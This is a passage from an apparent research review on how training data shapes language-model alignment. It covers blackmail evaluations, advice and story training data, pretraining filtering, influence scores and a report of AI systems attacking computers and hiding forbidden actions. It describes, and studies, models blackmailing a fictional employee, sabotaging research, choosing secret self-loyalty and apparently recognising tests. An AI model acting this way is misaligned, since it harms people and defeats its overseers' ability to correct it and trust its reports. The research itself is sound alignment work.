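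Training on the advice therefore worked as well as training on the similar dilemmas, using a twenty-eighth as much text. On an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior. Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

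### Whether the advice taught a general principle

If the model had learned by surface matching, the data closest to the test should have helped most. A conversation about a power grid shares few words with an email about an affair, and the assistant plays a different role in each. The score depends on what the model does, so ethical vocabulary alone would not improve it. This is good evidence that training on one kind of situation can change behavior in another through something other than shared wording.

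However, the advice worked only after the final rewriting, so its distance from the test can't explain why it worked. For both kinds of data, the content of the replies mattered far more than the situation. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but rewriting a reply can also change its length, its tone and what it recommends. A cleaner test would keep each recommendation and replace the reasons with equally long practical detail.

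The advice was also more similar to the test than it looks. To generate the conversations, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the problem they wanted to fix, which was a model willing to take extreme action for its own interests. The power-grid example and the blackmail test both concern human control over automated systems. Because the data and the test share this theme, transfer between them does not show that the model would treat a grieving user more kindly.

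The model's explanation for declining to blackmail Kyle suggests the same thing. After the advice training, the explanation includes his marriage and privacy but is mostly about integrity, legitimate oversight and whether people can trust AI systems. Declining counts as a caring answer, but concern for Kyle seems to have been a small part of the stated reasoning.

Variety might explain some of the difference in the audit, because the similar dilemmas all had much the same structure. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests, then added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of them. The tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the dilemmas. Good behavior learned in plain chats apparently depended partly on the format. In the research-sabotage dilemma, Sonnet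 4 also misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Neither change should affect a model with a firm general principle.

Another possibility is that the model recognized the test. Sonnet 4's pretraining data can't have described it, but training on ten thousand similar dilemmas could teach a model to recognize such traps. The model would then do well on the dilemmas but no better in the audit, which is what happened. This explanation fits the advice data less well, since those conversations contained no traps for the assistant.

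Reading the model's replies would not answer the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) translated a model's activations into text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented the situation as an evaluation but its replies did not mention one. Researchers could apply the same method to Sonnet 4 before and after each kind of training.

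### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained pretrained models on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well and on documents about Claude's constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats. Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm, often in ordinary conversations, and were not specifically about blackmail.

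As in the Pangolin experiment, descriptions changed how a model acted. The result also fits the persona selection model, according to which such stories would make considerate AI characters more likely before post-training selects one. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how deeply the models absorbed the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better also blackmailed less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had not merely memorized it. But the models had trained on different amounts and mixes of text, and training on more text could improve both recall and behavior without one affecting the other. The models also answered differently depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, which suggests that a model can describe a considerate character without fully adopting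 it. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The baseline in the story experiment skipped the document stage. Stories about competent but indifferent AIs, or about kind people with no AI in them, would have been a better control. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

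In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data of four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, including negative portrayals of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

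Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out another 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

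| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop after filtering supports the inference from the 2023 lists that training on writing about AI makes a model more likely to answer as a dangerous AI would. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data and removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI along with warnings and portrayals of AI villains, so the experiment does not show which kinds of writing mattered.

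The drop to 9% on the covered questions came from something close to training on the answers, since each question had about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the right choice. The held-out result is much stronger evidence of generalization, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and the two options may differ in style. In the successor example, the misaligned option openly mentions deceiving the evaluators. A model could do well by choosing whichever option sounds more like the AIs in the documents. Rewriting both options in equally neutral language would test this.

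The documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect on the covered questions and none on the held-out ones. If a model simply absorbed expectations about how AIs act, the effect of bad examples should have spread as widely as that of good ones. After identical post-training, the model that had read these documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Each condition had only one training run, so some of this could be chance.

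The benefit of the good examples was much larger and persisted. After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But in a separate experiment, pretraining on good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment from narrow training on bad ones.

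### How often alignment training generalizes

Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful assessment in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

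This mostly agrees with the earlier work. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and the advice data worked best, while several others barely helped. A success selected from many attempts shows that broad generalization is possible, but it is little evidence of how common it is. Lindsey's statement covers more of Anthropic's experience, but it is a general judgment and not a measured rate.

The audits are also an imperfect measure of generalization. In its investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. A model can therefore do well on a test that its developers kept out of training and still behave badly in a setting the test did not cover.

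Training aimed at a test can still generalize beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods that improved scores on public safety benchmarks. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and flattery, and optimized several benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one, which would support the idea that lack of variety was part of the problem with the similar dilemmas.

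### What retraining shows and influence scores miss

Training on a whole dataset captures effects that a sum of influence scores can miss, such as the benefit of varied wording in the Pangolin experiment. It also shows which effects remain after post-training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the pretrained model slightly worse but the finished assistant apparently better, so an influence score computed on the pretrained model could have the wrong sign for the assistant.

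A list of top texts might also reveal little because the dataset's effect is divided among so many documents. On the covered questions, documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, a change of about 2.1 in log-odds. Spread evenly over the 7.5 million documents, that change is about 0.0000003 each. Even if only the 2,800 or so documents about the same situation mattered, each would contribute less than 0.001 on average, compared with about 0.1 for many of the top texts in the 2023 study.

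But these experiments do not show which texts led to any one answer. When Sonnet 4 declines to blackmail Kyle after the advice training, the power-grid conversation might have influenced that choice a great deal or not at all. Retraining without each conversation separately would take far too much computation, so ranking them still requires influence scores. Adding data also leaves the same ambiguity as rewriting it, because stories about kind AIs could reduce blackmail even if stories about cruel ones had never caused it.

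Researchers could combine the two approaches using the models and data that Tice and colleagues released. They could take a held-out question that only the model trained with the good examples answers well, and rank the training texts by their contrast score for the aligned choice over the misaligned one. The synthetic documents should rank far above ordinary web text. If they do, removing the highest-ranked kinds of document and retraining would show whether the model had relied on particular situations, a writing style, or the reasons the AIs gave for their choices.
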